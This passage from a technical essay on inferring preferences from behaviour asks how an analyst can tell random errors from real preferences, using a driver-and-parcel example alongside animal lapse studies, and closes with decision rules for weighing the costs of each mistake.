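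Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, studied 152 rats that compared the number of clicks on their left and right. In their model, a rat begins each trial leaning towards one side, depending on which recent choices earned water. A strong lean can outweigh fairly clear evidence, and the resulting errors look like lapses when the analyst averages over trials. Adding the lean improved the model for 147 of the rats. On average, recent history affected 17 per cent of lapses, so the model keeps a random component for the rest.

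These accounts do not rule out exploration. Ashwood and colleagues mention it as one possible reason for the modes. Gupta and colleagues did not fit the exploration model, but their own model also predicts more lapses when the evidence is noisier, so the higher lapse rates for clicks or flashes alone do not distinguish between the two models. The results from one-sided changes in reward are stronger evidence for exploration, though they come from only a few rats.

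How an analyst should treat an error depends on which account explains it. Choices from a period when the driver was disengaged should be discounted as a block. A bias carried over from the previous trip belongs in the model of the driver's beliefs. An error whose frequency changes with the stakes belongs in the rational component, where it can influence the reward estimate.

### Auditing the discounted choices

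An audit starts by listing every choice whose posterior mean weight on the rational component is below one half. Suppose the driver passes the muddy fork 1,000 times and crosses 25 times. With a gap of 8 and epsilon at 0.05, the model predicts 25 crossings, so the total does not reveal a problem. But four of the 25 crossings were among the 20 trips when parcels lay in the mud.

The next step is to check whether the listed choices cluster by state, feature, person or time. Random choices would produce an average of 0.5 crossings in 20 trips, and four or more in only about one in 700 such records. A cluster that rare is a good reason to look further, but an analyst who checks 50 equally rare features has about a 7 per cent chance of finding one by luck.

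The way errors cluster suggests their cause. Runs of errors at unrelated forks point to disengagement, which outside evidence can help confirm. Ashwood and colleagues found that response times differed between engaged and disengaged periods in all 37 mice, with the most extreme times in the disengaged periods. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports that arousal and movements the task does not require also predict changes in a mouse's performance. For a driver, the analyst could look at reaction times or phone use. Errors that cluster in one person could mean that the person is careless or wants something the others do not. If the person is careless, errors will also appear at easy forks that have nothing in common.

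If the cluster follows a feature, the analyst should refit the model with that feature in the reward function. In the example, the best fit values the parcel at about 6.5. At that value, fetching the parcel is not quite worth crossing the mud, which explains why the driver does so on only four of the 20 trips. The refit raises the weights of the four crossings from 0.013 to about 0.88 and makes the 20 choices about 165 times as likely. If the parcel hypothesis has a prior probability of 1 per cent, its posterior probability is at most 63 per cent, so the analyst needs more data before relying on it. Where the discounted choices make up whole trips, as with the empty taxis in Shenzhen, a second goal may fit better than an extra feature.

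The analyst can then observe the state again, preferably with something changed. If crossings become more frequent when the parcel is worth more, random slips cannot explain them. The rat experiments used the same logic.

If the state will not recur, the analyst can ask the driver whether the crossing was deliberate. If drivers answer correctly 90 per cent of the time, the answer "deliberate" multiplies the odds by 9 and raises C from 28 to 78 per cent after a single crossing. The answer is weaker evidence if drivers tend to justify their slips afterwards.

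An audit also requires that the odd choices remain in the data. Knox and colleagues removed the subjects who preferred to hit a sheep, which would have made it impossible to audit those subjects' choices.

### Rates that vary by state

Letting the random-choice rate differ freely from fork to fork would make the driver's interest in parcels much harder to discover. If the parcel fork has its own epsilon with a uniform prior, one crossing raises C only from 1 to 3 per cent, and C passes 95 per cent after ten crossings in a row, compared with three when epsilon is fixed at 0.05.

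More generally, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explain in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* that an unusual reward or an unusual way of planning can account for any behaviour. For any observed behaviour, a demonstrator could ignore the reward function and act that way regardless. Setting epsilon to 1 at the parcel fork describes such a demonstrator in that one state.

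According to Shah and colleagues, the problem becomes manageable if we also assume either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner sees some tasks with a known reward. They tried both assumptions with a neural network that learned how the demonstrator plans. Learning the demonstrator's biases helped somewhat, but the network planned so inexactly that a standard planner with a slightly wrong model of the demonstrator did better.

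A beta that varies by state has the same weakness, since a beta of zero at the parcel fork makes a crossing as likely as a detour. Lerner (2024) proposes such a model in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, in which beta and the reward both depend on a state's features. When both use the same features, swapping the two sets of weights leaves every probability unchanged, so data from one demonstrator cannot show which set defines the reward. Lerner therefore assumes several identified people who share a reward but differ in where they are skilled. The evidence for the model is slight, because Lerner did not run most of the planned experiments.

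A varying rate is safer if it depends on conditions that probably do not affect the reward, such as hours spent driving, and if the rates at all forks share a prior that favours small values. With the beta(1, 19) prior, one crossing can still raise C to 28 per cent, and three can raise it to 99 per cent.

Whether to vary epsilon or beta depends on how behavior changes. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* examines two rats closely and reports that their periods of better and worse performance differed mainly in how strongly the stimulus influenced choice. A beta that changes over time describes this better than a burst of random choices.

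### Weighing the two mistakes

The analyst can make two mistakes about a crossing. False acceptance means treating a slip as a preference, and false dismissal means treating a preference as a slip. Let F and D be their costs, and p the probability that the driver wants the parcel. Acting on the preference has the lower expected cost when

p × D > (1 − p) × F

which means that p must exceed F / (F + D). The table applies this rule to the parcel, with the same prior of 1 per cent and the same gap of 8 under both hypotheses.

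| Cost of false dismissal relative to false acceptance | Probability needed to act | Crossings needed at epsilon = 0.05 | Largest epsilon at which one crossing is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 99% | 3 | None, since one crossing gives at most 97% |
| One tenth | 91% | 2 | 0.0013 |
| Equal | 50% | 2 | 0.02 |
| 5 times | 17% | 1 | 0.096 |
| 20 times | 5% | 1 | 0.34 |

A system that passes on only its most probable reward function cannot apply this rule, because it switches to C when C's probability reaches 50 per cent, however serious each kind of error would be. The analyst can still allow for the harm from errors by changing epsilon. A value below about 0.02 makes the system accept C after one crossing, which suits a preference that would be harmful to miss, while a value between 0.02 and 0.18 makes it wait for a second crossing. This method is crude because the same epsilon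 also governs every other choice in the record. An analyst who can keep the whole posterior should set epsilon to the rate at which people really choose at random, and account for the harm from errors when the vehicle chooses an action.

For example, suppose a vehicle maximises expected reward over the posterior. Crossing the mud reduces its reward by 8 and has a 28 per cent chance of fetching something the driver wants, so it should cross if the parcel would be worth more than about 29 to a driver who wants it. A vehicle that plans with the most probable reward function would ignore the parcel, whatever its value, until the driver had crossed twice.

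Planning with the average has its own risk, because the odds bound limits probabilities but not expected values. Suppose one hypothesis values the parcel at 100,000 and has a prior of 1 in 100,000. Before any crossing, it adds 1 to the expected value of fetching the parcel, which is too little to justify driving through mud. One accidental crossing raises this to about 39, and the vehicle starts driving through mud to fetch parcels. The prior therefore has to limit how large rewards can be, even with a robust likelihood.

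Asking the driver is often better than risking either mistake. If each mistake carries a loss of 8 and p is 28 per cent, the better choice without asking is to ignore the parcel, with an expected loss of 0.28 × 8, or about 2.2. A reliable answer is worth getting if asking for it carries a smaller loss than that.
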